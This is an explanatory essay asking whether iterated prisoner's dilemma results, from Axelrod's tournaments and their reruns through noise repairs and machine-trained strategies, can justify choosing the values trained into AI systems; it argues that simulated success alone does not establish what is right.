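# Can simulated cooperation payoffs justify the values we train into AI?

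## What is the argument from simulated cooperation to AI values?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One of its long-running questions is how cooperation can start and last among agents who care only about their own gain. Since about 1980, researchers have studied this question by writing rules of behaviour as short computer programs, having the programs play each other for points, and comparing their scores. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the best-known of these contests, in which a simple cooperative rule called tit for tat scored highest. Some people who work on artificial intelligence argue that if cooperative rules win, designers should give AI systems the values those rules express, or let the systems evolve such values by playing the same kind of game.

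The argument goes from scores in a game to a recommendation about how to build AI. Whether it works depends a good deal on the details of the game.

### The game, played once and played repeatedly

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. The table gives the points one player earns, with the numbers Axelrod used.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
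|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **You defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

T stands for temptation, R for reward, P for punishment and S for the sucker's payoff. Defecting earns more in either column (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so a player who wants points should defect whatever the other does. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S create the same dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) adds the condition that R must exceed the average of T and S, which is 2.5 here, so that a pair can't do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

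In the iterated game, the same two players play repeatedly, and each can react to what the other did before. Theorists usually leave the length open. If both players knew which round was the last, neither would have a reason to cooperate in it, since the other could not respond afterwards. Knowing that, they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. To avoid a known last round, theorists assume that after every round there is a probability w that another follows. The average length is then 1/(1 − w) rounds, or ten when w = 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the mathematics barely changes if w instead stands for how much the players value the next round's points relative to the current round's.

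A strategy is a complete rule for playing this longer game, specifying a move for every possible history of play. Simple examples are always defecting and always cooperating. Another strategy, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Cooperation that depends on partners meeting repeatedly and responding in kind is called direct reciprocity.

### When tit for tat holds its ground

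In a population where everybody plays tit for tat, each pair cooperates throughout, so each player's expected payoff is R + wR + w²R + …, which equals R/(1 − w). Could a newcomer with a different strategy earn more?

A permanent defector takes T in the first round. After that the tit-for-tat player defects as well, and the newcomer gets P for as long as the game lasts, for a total of T + wP/(1 − w). This is no improvement so long as

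R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and collecting terms gives w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is 2/4, or 1/2.

A subtler newcomer alternates between defecting and cooperating. Against tit for tat, it earns T, then S when the other player retaliates, then T again, and so on, for a total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Since 1 − w² equals (1 − w)(1 + w), this total is no more than the R/(1 − w) earned through mutual cooperation if R(1 + w) ≥ T + wS. That requires w to be at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 with the standard payoffs.

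The permanent defector and the alternator are the only newcomers that need checking, because tit for tat depends only on its opponent's last move. If an opponent does best by cooperating when tit for tat is about to cooperate, both players keep cooperating. If it does best by defecting, tit for tat defects on the next move. The opponent can then either keep defecting, which is permanent defection, or cooperate to restore the other's cooperation, which is alternation. Tit for tat therefore holds out against every possible newcomer when w is at least the larger of the two fractions, 2/3. At w = 0.6, a tit-for-tat player among other tit-for-tat players expects 7.5 points and a permanent defector only 6.5, but an alternator expects about 7.8.

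Biologists use a stricter test for this sort of resistance, proposed by John Maynard Smith. If V(i, j) is what strategy i earns against strategy j, then i is evolutionarily stable when, for every other strategy j, either V(i, i) > V(j, i), or else V(i, i) = V(j, i) and V(i, j) > V(j, j). In other words, a newcomer must earn less against the established strategy than that strategy earns against itself. If the two tie, the established strategy must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against its own kind. With w = 0.9, tit for tat passes against permanent defection, by 30 points to 14. It fails against unconditional cooperation because players using either strategy always cooperate with each other, so all four scores are 30 and the payoffs don't prevent unconditional cooperation from becoming more common by chance.

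No strategy in the iterated game passes Maynard Smith's test if every rule may enter because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, every strategy has some rival that plays identically whenever the two meet. Writers who call tit for tat stable use a weaker standard, which requires only that no rare newcomer scores strictly more than the established players. Permanent defection also meets that standard. For example, a lone tit-for-tat player among permanent defectors earns 9 points per match, while the defectors earn 10 from each other.

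### From tournaments to populations

In a tournament, the list of strategies is fixed. Each strategy plays all the others, and often a copy of itself, and the one with the highest total score wins. In an evolutionary model, strategies that score well become more common and those that score badly become rarer, so the scores then change because each strategy faces a different mix of opponents.

A tournament and an evolutionary model can rank the same strategies differently. In a three-strategy tournament with w = 0.9, permanent defection wins with 74 points, ahead of tit for tat with 69 and unconditional cooperation with 60. The defector gets 50 of its points from the match against the unconditional cooperator. In the evolutionary model, suppose each strategy starts with a third of the population and its share grows in proportion to its score. The defectors gain at first and peak at about 41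 per cent, but their gains come from unconditional cooperators, who are becoming scarce. After five generations, tit for tat is the most common strategy and the defectors are dying out. To do well in an evolutionary model, a strategy must score well against other successful strategies, whereas in a tournament it can also benefit from points won against weak ones.

The growth rule in that example is one form of the replicator dynamics. In continuous time the equation is

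dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄),

where xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ is the average score of those players, and f̄ is the average score of everyone. A strategy with an above-average score spreads, and it spreads faster the further above average it is. The word "fitness" in these models means no more than fᵢ, the score that sets how fast others copy the strategy. Genes need not come into it. Suppose each player picks someone at random, compares their latest payoffs and, if the other did better, switches to that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. A population of such imitators follows the replicator dynamics, according to a 1998 result by Schlag that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Imitators can only copy what they can find, however, so the equation never introduces a strategy that nobody is using yet.

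One case is worth working through. Put tit for tat and permanent defection alone in a large population, with w = 0.9 and random meetings. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When the types meet, the defector earns 14 and the tit-for-tat player 9. If x is the share of tit for tat, its players average

30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x,

while the defectors average

14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x.

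The replicator equation then becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(17x − 1), so the sign of dx/dt depends on the last factor. Tit for tat spreads until it takes over if it starts above 1/17 of the population, just under 6 per cent, and dies out if it starts below that. If it starts at 10 per cent and the population changes generation by generation, it exceeds half the population in the thirteenth generation. If it starts at 3 per cent, it drops to 2.9 per cent in the next generation and keeps falling.

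Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation*, gives a general formula for this tipping point. Without the added punishments that the model was built to study, it is

(P − S) / (2P − T − S + (R − P)/(1 − w)).

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 1/197 when w = 0.99, 1/7 when w = 0.8 and 1/3 when w = 2/3. At w = 1/2 it reaches 1, so no mixture favours tit for tat. A population can therefore end up in either of two states, and which one it reaches depends on its starting mix as well as on which strategy would earn more if everyone adopted it.

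### The argument in premises

People seldom spell out the argument from results like these to the values of AI systems. The essay series *Morality as Cooperation*, on the internet forum LessWrong, comes closer than most. *Morality as Cooperation Part II* starts from a group of intelligent agents who pursue their own objectives. It assumes that their payoffs broadly resemble a prisoner's dilemma and observes that agents who consistently cooperate with each other gain more over time. *Morality as Cooperation Part I* proposes experiments that build on this idea. Researchers would use simple AI agents as subjects and evolutionary algorithms for "deriving, debugging, and improving moral systems". These algorithms keep the variants that score best and vary them again. The company Softmax also researches interaction among simulated agents as a source of alignment.

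Spelled out, the reasoning needs something like these premises:

1. Strategy X does best in the simulation.
2. X would still do best under realistic conditions, with mistakes, unfamiliar opponents, uneven patterns of contact and different payoffs.
3. The payoffs measure what matters.
4. What does best, by a measure of what matters, ought to be adopted.

The conclusion is that developers should train AI systems towards X. This makes X the normative target, meaning the behaviour that a system ought to learn.

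The opening premise needs qualifying, because which strategy is "best" depends on the opponents, and no strategy is best against every possible field. Permanent defection scores highest against entrants that ignore what has happened so far, but unconditional cooperation beats it when the others all start by cooperating and answer any defection with endless retaliation. Researchers can still find strategies that do well in many settings, and they keep finding better ones. *Evolving General Cooperation with a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) introduces the Bayesian Reciprocator, a player that uses probabilities to infer what others want and how they play. In an evolutionary competition, it outcompeted the existing simple strategies and sustained cooperation over a wider range of environments and error rates.

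A result of that kind also supports the claim about realistic conditions, but only for the range the researchers tried. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) gives some reason for caution. It reports that strategies which excelled in Axelrod's set-up often failed against a wider variety of opponents. In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) survey game theory in AI alignment, including a small line of work that evolves norms and cooperative traits in AI agents by mutation and selection. They add that research on learning from human preferences currently has stronger formal guarantees than research on social simulation and long-term evolution.

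The researcher sets the payoffs before the first round, such as 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The claim in *Morality as Cooperation Part II* that agents who cooperate with one another do better jointly follows from these assumed payoffs, without running a simulation. A simulation can show that cooperation survives among players who would each gain in the short run by abandoning it. This finding is surprising to anyone who knows only the one-shot game, but it does not establish whether the points represent anything worth having.

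The last item on the list is a bridge premise, which links a fact about what succeeds to a claim about what someone ought to do. More simulations could strengthen the claims about performance and robustness more or less indefinitely without strengthening this premise.

### Explaining, predicting and justifying

Much of the research cited for the argument asks why cooperation exists, so it did not need to connect its results to AI values. *The emergence of cooperation among egoists* (Axelrod, 1981) asks when self-interested agents will come to cooperate without an authority to make them. Recent papers tend to draw the same kind of conclusion. In 2026 Morozov and Feigel published a model in which cooperation arises when players respond differently to different opponents. In the press release, AlphaGalileo's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, Feigel draws a conclusion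 about origins: if cooperation needs no elaborate rules or sophisticated thinking, "it becomes much easier to understand how complex biological systems evolved".

A model can offer a possible explanation of how cooperation arose without predicting what the next population will do. That prediction would require the population's actual payoffs, its mix of strategies and the way its players copy each other. In the two-strategy case above, 5 per cent of reciprocators leads to universal defection and 7 per cent to universal cooperation, so a small difference in the mix can reverse the outcome. Prediction is harder still with more strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mathematical results on stability with simulations that seem to conflict with them, and suggests that theorists do not yet understand these games well enough to predict which strategies will emerge under various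 plausible conditions.

Showing how a norm could evolve does not justify it, as a model of fairness illustrates. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a game in which two players each demand a share of a cake and get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. Under the replicator dynamics, with ten slices and random starting populations, everyone ended up demanding half in roughly 62 per cent of cases. Skyrms claimed only that this finding, together with results for populations in which like tends to meet like, was "a beginning of an explanation of the origin of our concept of justice". In other runs the population settled into a mixture of greedy and modest demands. The same mathematics explains that outcome equally well, but it does not make the unequal shares fair. If we think the equal split is just, we must have some reason besides its having evolved.

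### Three versions of the argument

How much a defender of the argument has to prove depends on which version of the bridge premise they use. There are at least three, and people switch between them.

The most ambitious version of the argument is moral and holds that success makes a value right. People who hold that evolution converges on moral values sometimes appear to mean this. It requires payoffs to measure moral worth, or at least track it. When w, the chance that partners meet again, is 0.9, tit for tat can take over a population of defectors from a starting share of 6 per cent. At w = 0.4, defectors outscore reciprocators in every possible mixture. If success made values right, betrayal would therefore become right whenever people were likely to part. A defender could correctly reply that duties vary with circumstances, but few people would accept that we may cheat strangers because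 they are passing through. The defender could instead say that only success under suitable conditions counts, but would then need a reason for preferring those conditions, and the simulation cannot supply one.

A weaker version of the argument appeals to self-interest. It claims that a value's success in simulation gives agents who want the payoffs a reason to hold that value. This version requires only that the points measure what the agent wants. The reasoning is sound within its limited scope, but it also gives the agent a reason to abandon the value when defecting would earn more points, as it does when too few other players reciprocate or when the agent will probably never meet the other party again.

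Applying the argument to AI also raises the question of whose interest is at stake. The philosopher Peter Danielson treats the prisoner's dilemma as the problem of designing an agent that will play well against many likely opponents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conditional strategies are more convincing in that setting than as moves by a player in the middle of a game, because a designer can fix a rule in advance and the agent need not reconsider it when tempted to defect. This fits AI development fairly well. But the reason to reciprocate is then the designer's, who may want the system to earn points for its owner, while the people it deals with may want something else.

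The most modest version of the argument, the survival version, is that a value which does well in the simulation can last. The payoffs need to track what gets copied, but they need not measure anything good. A developer might reasonably want to know whether a disposition would persist among competing systems before relying on it, and a simulation that matched the real competition could count against some candidates. It would not show which of the remaining candidates to train, since permanent defection also lasts. At w = 0.9, defection withstands any group of tit-for-tat players smaller than 1/17 of the population. A candidate that fails in the simulation may still be worth having. Unconditional cooperators vanish from many of these models because imitators copy whoever has the most points, but AI companies decide which systems to train, copy and withdraw, and they could keep a kind disposition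 in use even if it were unprofitable.

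## What did Axelrod's tournaments show, and do they hold up?

Axelrod ran two tournaments at the end of the 1970s. He published the results in journals in 1980 and described them for general readers in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

### The two tournaments

The first tournament drew fourteen programs from game theorists in five disciplines. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program called RANDOM that chose its moves by chance. Every match lasted 200 moves. Two programs that always cooperated would earn 600 points each, and two that always defected would earn 200. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points.

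Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, though for this tournament he ignored defections on the last two moves. The top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points. The best of the other programs averaged 401.

The order among those eight depended heavily on Downing, a program that finished tenth. Downing kept estimates of how often its opponent cooperated after Downing had cooperated and after it had defected. If the estimates were close, it treated the opponent as unresponsive and defected. Both estimates started at one half, so Downing always opened with two defections, and most of the nice programs never recovered from the retaliation that followed. Tit for tat's replies happened to lead Downing to cooperate. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015; this is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol) reprints the full table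 of scores. Tit for tat earned 597 points against Downing, while the programs that finished third to eighth earned between 158 and 309. If we leave out the Downing matches and average the rest, the third-placed program wins with 509 and tit for tat comes second with 498.

Axelrod also found at least three programs that would have beaten tit for tat if anyone had entered them. One was the sample program he had mailed to contestants, tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row.

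Axelrod sent his analysis of the first tournament to the entrants in the second. The 62 entrants included many computer hobbyists, and RANDOM brought the field to 63 programs. This time the entrants didn't know how long a match would last. Axelrod drew five match lengths at random beforehand and used the same five for every pair. Anatol Rapoport re-entered tit for tat, and it won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice. John Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats, which came 24th. One of its opponents, Tester, defected on the first move and, if the other player did not retaliate, went on to defect every other move. Because Tester never defected twice in a row against it, tit for two tats never retaliated.

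Axelrod then checked how far the result depended on the entrants. He built six hypothetical tournaments by giving some types of entry more weight, and tit for tat won five of them and came second in the other. He also simulated future rounds in which high scorers became more common, and tit for tat stayed in the lead for a thousand generations. Harrington, the one program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about two hundred generations and then died out as the weak programs it exploited disappeared. All these checks used the same 63 programs, so they could not show how tit for tat would fare against strategies nobody had submitted.

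### From results to advice

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to its being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". In a later chapter, he draws four suggestions for players from these findings: don't be envious, don't be the first to defect, reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. The advice is for someone who wants points. Axelrod also says that no rule is best in every environment, and that defecting first can be worthwhile if the players are unlikely to meet again.

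In the next chapter, which is for reformers, the advice becomes partly moral. Axelrod recommends teaching reciprocity because reciprocators make exploitation unprofitable, which helps people they will never meet. He argues that unconditional cooperators spoil the exploiter and leave the rest of the community to deal with the result. He grants that reciprocity is no "morality of aspiration", but he also writes that tit for tat does well by promoting the mutual interest and that "A moral person couldn't do much better." The tournaments support his claim that reciprocators make exploitation unprofitable, but they have no bearing on whether a moral person could do better, which depends, as he says, on one's standard of morality.

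### Rerunning the second tournament

The code for the first tournament is lost. For the second, the entries' Fortran code survives, but the final program that ran the matches does not. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, wrote an interface that runs the original entries from modern software, so they did not have to guess what any contestant had meant. Axelrod's report gives only four of the five match lengths (63, 77, 151 and 308), so they calculated the fifth, 156, from the average length. They ran the whole tournament 25,000 times because some entries make random choices.

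Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won about 31 per cent. Axelrod's result was therefore the most likely one, but with different random numbers another program would have won more than a third of the time. Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat, with extra rules for escaping from mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 moves it also checks whether the opponent looks random or very uncooperative, and if so it starts defecting.

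Most of the other programs finished within a few places of their original rank. The main exception near the top was Danny Champion's, which dropped from second to twelfth. Its code never reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves, so the count could carry over from one match to the next. Knight and colleagues fixed this bug before running the tournament. The bug may not have affected the 1980 result, because it would have done no harm if Axelrod ran each match separately.

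The reruns also show that programs cooperated on 75 per cent of moves on average. Contestants in the second tournament knew that tit for tat had won the first, and many of them wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated readily with it. Its second win is therefore weaker as independent confirmation of the first.

To see how other entrants might have changed the results, Knight and colleagues took 209 strategies from Axelrod-Python, an open-source library, and added them to the original field in every possible group of one to four. Tit for tat won 85 per cent of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72 per cent with two, 61 per cent with three and 75 per cent with four. Even with four newcomers, though, 63 of the 67 entrants were from the original field. When all 209 joined, for a field of 272, the best original program, Borufsen's, came 16th. Eleven of the top thirteen were strategies that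 researchers had trained by machine.

### Trained strategies and random fields

In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained these strategies by having an algorithm search for the settings of a general template that scored best against a large set of opponents. One template is a table with a move for each of the 64 possible combinations of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the player's own last two moves. The search sets the moves in the table. In a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, trained strategies took the top eleven places by median score, and tit for tat never won.

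The simplest of the eleven remembers only the previous round. It starts by cooperating and continues as long as both players cooperate. If the opponent defects while it cooperates, it cooperates again 52 per cent of the time. If it defects while the opponent cooperates, it always defects again, whereas tit for tat would cooperate. After mutual defection, it cooperates 12 per cent of the time. It is therefore nice in Axelrod's sense, but once a conflict begins, it takes advantage of any opponent that backs down.

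These results show that a search can find a strategy that beats a known set of opponents. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar opponents, because the training opponents and the tournament entrants came largely from the same library. Nikoleta Glynatsi of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, working with Knight and Harper, tested much more varied fields by running 45,686 tournaments, each with 3 to 195 entrants drawn at random from 195 strategies. Some matches had a fixed length and others ended at random, with or without errors. Trained strategies still took ten of the top fifteen places in fixed-length tournaments without errors. An earlier version of the study, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), reported that tit for tat typically finished about a third of the way down the table in tournaments of that type.

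Glynatsi, Knight and Harper conclude that no strategy did well in every variation. The strategy that led their fixed-length, error-free tournaments dropped out of the top fifteen when matches had both errors and random endings. But one strategy, a machine with sixteen internal states trained with errors in 5 per cent of moves, came close to being an exception. Its median rank put it in the top four in all four types of tournament, at least when the error rate and the chance of ending were no more than 10 per cent.

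### Choosing how to pick a winner

A tournament's result depends on its format as well as its entrants. Rapoport and colleagues reused the scores from Axelrod's first tournament but divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final. They did this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program, but it won only 11 per cent of these tournaments, while two other programs won 30 and 25 per cent.

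This is weaker evidence against tit for tat than it looks. The finalists were nearly always nice programs, which earned about 600 points from each other, so a few points decided the winner. Both rivals scored 600 against tit for tat, which scored 595. A program that cooperated for 198 moves and then defected on the last two would produce exactly those scores. The rivals' advantage came from the match having a known length, and Axelrod removed that condition in the second tournament.

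Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by the number of matches they won. Tit for tat came last with none, because it never defects more often than its opponent and so can never outscore it. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, they found that those that won more matches tended to earn fewer points overall. But if the points stand for what a player wants, the player has no reason to care whether the opponent got more. Counting wins turns the prisoner's dilemma into a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Counting points, as Axelrod did, seems better for studying cooperation, though it means his rules already favoured programs that were not envious.

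### Axelrod's list, trait by trait

Niceness has held up best. The top trained strategies in Harper and colleagues' tournament never defected first. The main exception is short matches. Glynatsi and Knight found that mostly defecting strategies took the top places once the chance of a match ending after each move reached about one in ten. That is well below the one-in-three chance needed for a player to gain by defecting in a population of tit for tat, probably because the tournaments included many strategies that were easier to exploit.

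Axelrod's advice to be provocable has also held up. In all four types of tournament, strategies that cooperated more often after an opponent defected tended to finish lower, especially when matches were likely to be short.

The evidence on forgiveness is harder to interpret, partly because the word can mean either letting a defection pass or retaliating and then making peace. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper found that tournament winners tended to cooperate about half the time after an opponent's defection, which is more lenient than tit for tat. Overall, though, such leniency was associated with worse results. The likely explanation is that some leniency helps and a lot of it hurts. Errors strengthen the case for leniency, since tit for tat also punishes accidental defections. The researchers did not record the sequences of moves needed to test whether making peace after retaliating helps, and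 the trained strategy with a one-round memory did well without it.

Axelrod's advice against envy needs the most careful revision. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper replace it with "be a little envious", because winners often cooperated with strong opponents and took extra points from weak ones. But trying to beat everyone still fails. In the tournament with 176 strategies, permanent defection outscored about 162 of its 175 opponents but did not make the top fifteen on points. The strategy with the highest median score outscored only about 48 opponents. Strategies designed to extort a larger share from every opponent also did poorly.

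Simplicity has held up worst, since most of the leading strategies are complicated, but part of Axelrod's case for it may still be right. He thought a clear strategy did well because the other player could understand it and see that cooperating was the better choice. His contestants could study the first tournament and write new programs in response. These tournaments use a fixed library of strategies that nobody rewrites after seeing who won, so they offer little reward for being easy to understand.

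Glynatsi, Knight and Harper also recommend adapting to the environment, which was not on Axelrod's list. In most types of tournament, the winner cooperated about as often as the average entrant. They suggest that this may explain tit for tat's early success, since a player that copies its opponents cooperates about as much as they do. This advice is an uncomfortable guide to what values an AI system should have, because following it among defectors means defecting.

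### What the field does to the first premise

A strategy's average score in a round robin is

sᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ V(i, j),

where pⱼ is the share of i's matches that are against j and V(i, j), as before, is what i earns in them. Changing the entrants changes the shares and can reverse the order of two strategies, even though each still plays exactly as before. That is how leaving out Downing costs tit for tat the first tournament, and why tit for two tats would have won that tournament but came 24th in the next.

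The premise that strategy X does best in the simulation is therefore incomplete until we say who else took part and how the organisers picked the winner, because those choices partly determine which strategy wins. In the 2004 tournament, which allowed multiple entries, a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that recognised each other and colluded to raise one member's score. Three of them took the top places, as Glynatsi and Knight recount. If we drew values from that result, we would be endorsing collusion.

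A defender of the argument could broaden X from tit for tat to a general disposition to start by cooperating, keep cooperating with those who do the same, and retaliate against those who don't. That version fits most of the evidence from long matches, but it leaves much unspecified, including how to treat an opponent that is easy to exploit. Tit for tat cooperates again once its opponent does, while some of the trained strategies that outscore it keep defecting. The defender could instead choose the sixteen-state machine, which did well across the widest range of conditions. But that strategy is a list of transitions between numbered states, and someone would still have to work out what value, if any, it expresses before training an AI system to hold it.

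## What happens when players make mistakes?

In Axelrod's tournaments, every program made the move it chose and saw its opponent's move correctly. Real players sometimes fail at either, and game theorists call these failures noise. In an error of action, a player means to cooperate but defects, or the reverse. Both players see what happened, so the player at fault can know it and make amends. In an error of perception, one player cooperates but the other believes it defected. The two then remember the match differently, and each may think the other is to blame.

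### How one slip undoes tit for tat

*Include noise*, a page in the documentation for the Axelrod-Python software library, shows a match between two tit-for-tat players who sometimes make a move they didn't intend. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First player** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | D | D |
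| **Second player** | C | C | C | C | D | C | D | D | D | D |

In round 4, the first player defects by mistake. The second player copies that defection in round 5, while the first copies the second's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting, and each averages (T + S)/2, or 2.5 points a round instead of 3. In round 8, the second player should cooperate but defects by mistake. After that, each copies the other's defection and earns 1 point a round until one of them makes another mistake.

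If the first player had slipped in round 8 instead, it would have cooperated, and both players would have gone back to cooperating. A slip during the alternating phase is as likely to restore cooperation as to start mutual defection, and a slip during mutual cooperation or mutual defection leads back to alternation. Over a long match, the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. The average score is ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25, which is what two players would earn if they chose every move by tossing a coin.

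This long-run average is the same however rare the errors are, as long as they keep happening. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit for tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". But the decline takes longer when errors are rarer. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the expected score is about 2.69 in round 34 and 2.27 in round 200. With a 0.1 per cent chance, it is still 2.81 in round 200, so very rare errors do limited damage in a match of ordinary length.

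### Three repairs

Molander's remedy is generous tit for tat, which always cooperates after the other player cooperates and still cooperates with some probability q after a defection. If q is 1/3, a mistaken defection leads on average to two more one-sided defections before one of the players forgives. With errors in 1 per cent of moves, two such players average about 2.97 points a round.

A player that forgives too readily invites exploitation, which limits how high q can be. Suppose the match has no foreseeable end. An opponent that defects once gains T − R immediately. It cooperates in the next round, but the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the opponent R − S. The defection does not pay if (1 − q)(R − S) ≥ T − R, so q can be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). An opponent that always defects averages qT + (1 − q)P, which is no more than R if q is at most (R − P)/(T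 − P). The highest safe value satisfies both conditions:

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

With the standard payoffs the two limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so generous tit for tat can safely overlook one defection in three.

Contrite tit for tat makes amends for mistakes instead of relying on chance. It gives each player a "standing", either good or bad. Cooperating always earns a good standing. Defecting earns a bad one unless it is justified, meaning that the player was in good standing and the other was not. Contrite tit for tat cooperates unless defecting is justified, so a player that defects by mistake accepts one retaliation without hitting back.

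Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move if it earned T or R and switches if it earned P or S. So it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. The table shows how pairs of players using each rule respond when the first player makes a mistake, with the first player's move listed first.

| | Tit for tat | Contrite tit for tat | Win-stay lose-shift |
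|---|---|---|---|
| The slip | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| One round later | C, D | C, D | D, D |
| Two rounds later | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| Three rounds later | C, D | C, C | C, C |

When a contrite player defects by mistake, both players end up with equal scores, because each earns 5 points in one of the two affected rounds and nothing in the other. Under win-stay lose-shift, the player that defects by mistake gets T + P, or 6 points, and its partner gets only 1. Two rounds of cooperation would also have given the first player 2R, or 6 points, so the mistake doesn't lower its score, and a player that defected on purpose would do just as well.

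Win-stay lose-shift deters deliberate defection in a long match only if 2R is greater than T + P, and with the standard payoffs the two are equal. If the match may end after any round, a defector may never be punished. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give the condition for stability as R + wR > T + wP, where w is the probability of another round. The standard payoffs fail this condition for every w below 1. At w = 0.9, a player who always defects against win-stay lose-shift expects about 31 points, while two win-stay lose-shift players expect 30 each.

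Contrite tit for tat is instead vulnerable to errors of perception. If one player wrongly believes that the other has defected, it retaliates and considers itself justified. The other player knows of no offence, so it sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates too. Boerlijst and colleagues find that this leads to the same alternation as with tit for tat, at 2.5 points a round. Win-stay lose-shift recovers from this error in two rounds because its moves don't depend on who was at fault. Generous tit for tat also recovers, though it may take longer. Boerlijst and colleagues also constructed a variant called Prudent Pavlov, with simpler rules for standing, which is evolutionarily stable and recovers from both kinds of error.

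### Which repair does best?

A rule that restores cooperation with its own kind may still do badly against defectors. In a long match with a permanent defector, tit for tat and contrite tit for tat settle into defection and earn 1 point a round. Generous tit for tat keeps cooperating a third of the time and averages 2/3 of a point a round. Win-stay lose-shift cooperates every other round and averages 1/2. Defectors earn 1 point a round from each other, so neither generous tit for tat nor win-stay lose-shift can easily get started in a population of defectors.

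In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations with many different strategies, each with its own probabilities of cooperating after the opponent had just cooperated or defected. They found that a small share of tit-for-tat players was essential for cooperation to emerge. Once those players had reduced the number of defectors, a more generous strategy replaced tit for tat. *Discover* magazine described this as a story in which nice players need help from less nice ones, who then disappear. Sigmund told the magazine that he did not want to suggest that such a tendency towards generosity was usual.

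The next year, *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reported longer simulations in which mutation kept introducing new strategies. This time win-stay lose-shift did unexpectedly well, because it corrects mistakes and exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects against one by accident, it earns T and so keeps defecting. Few people would call this trait a virtue, but it helps cooperation last by stopping unconditional cooperators from spreading through the population and making it an easy target for defectors.

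*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared the three repairs using tournaments, mathematical analysis and simulations in which successful strategies became more common. Generous tit for tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit for tat did even better when they had, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Wu and Axelrod concluded that win-stay lose-shift was not robust, whereas Nowak and Sigmund had suggested that it was more robust than tit for tat. Both conclusions could hold for different opponents, since win-stay lose-shift does well in a mostly cooperative population and badly among persistent defectors.

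Contrite strategies usually prevailed in simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues, which included errors of action but not errors of perception, the kind that contrite tit for tat cannot repair. The researchers started with a population of permanent defectors, set the error rate at 0.1 per cent and let random new strategies enter. With T raised to 5.5, 79 of 100 runs ended with contrite tit for tat or close relatives of it. With T lowered to 3.5, 71 runs did, and another 20 ended with win-stay lose-shift or something similar. The remaining nine settled on a strategy that alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection and earns only 2 points a round.

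### Tournaments with noise

When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with errors in 1 per cent of moves, the rankings changed substantially. The average rate of cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent. Tit for tat cooperated on 70 per cent of its moves and lost its lead to a program that cooperated on 61 per cent. Borufsen's program, which had rules for escaping cycles of retaliation, came tenth, also ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues point out that the comparison is a little unfair, because many contestants would probably have added error correction if the rules had mentioned errors.

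Some contestants had included such features anyway. These had been of little use in Axelrod's cooperative, error-free tournament but became valuable once players could make mistakes. In the larger field of 272 strategies, the best of Axelrod's original entries came 16th without noise, fifth with 1 per cent noise and third with 5 per cent.

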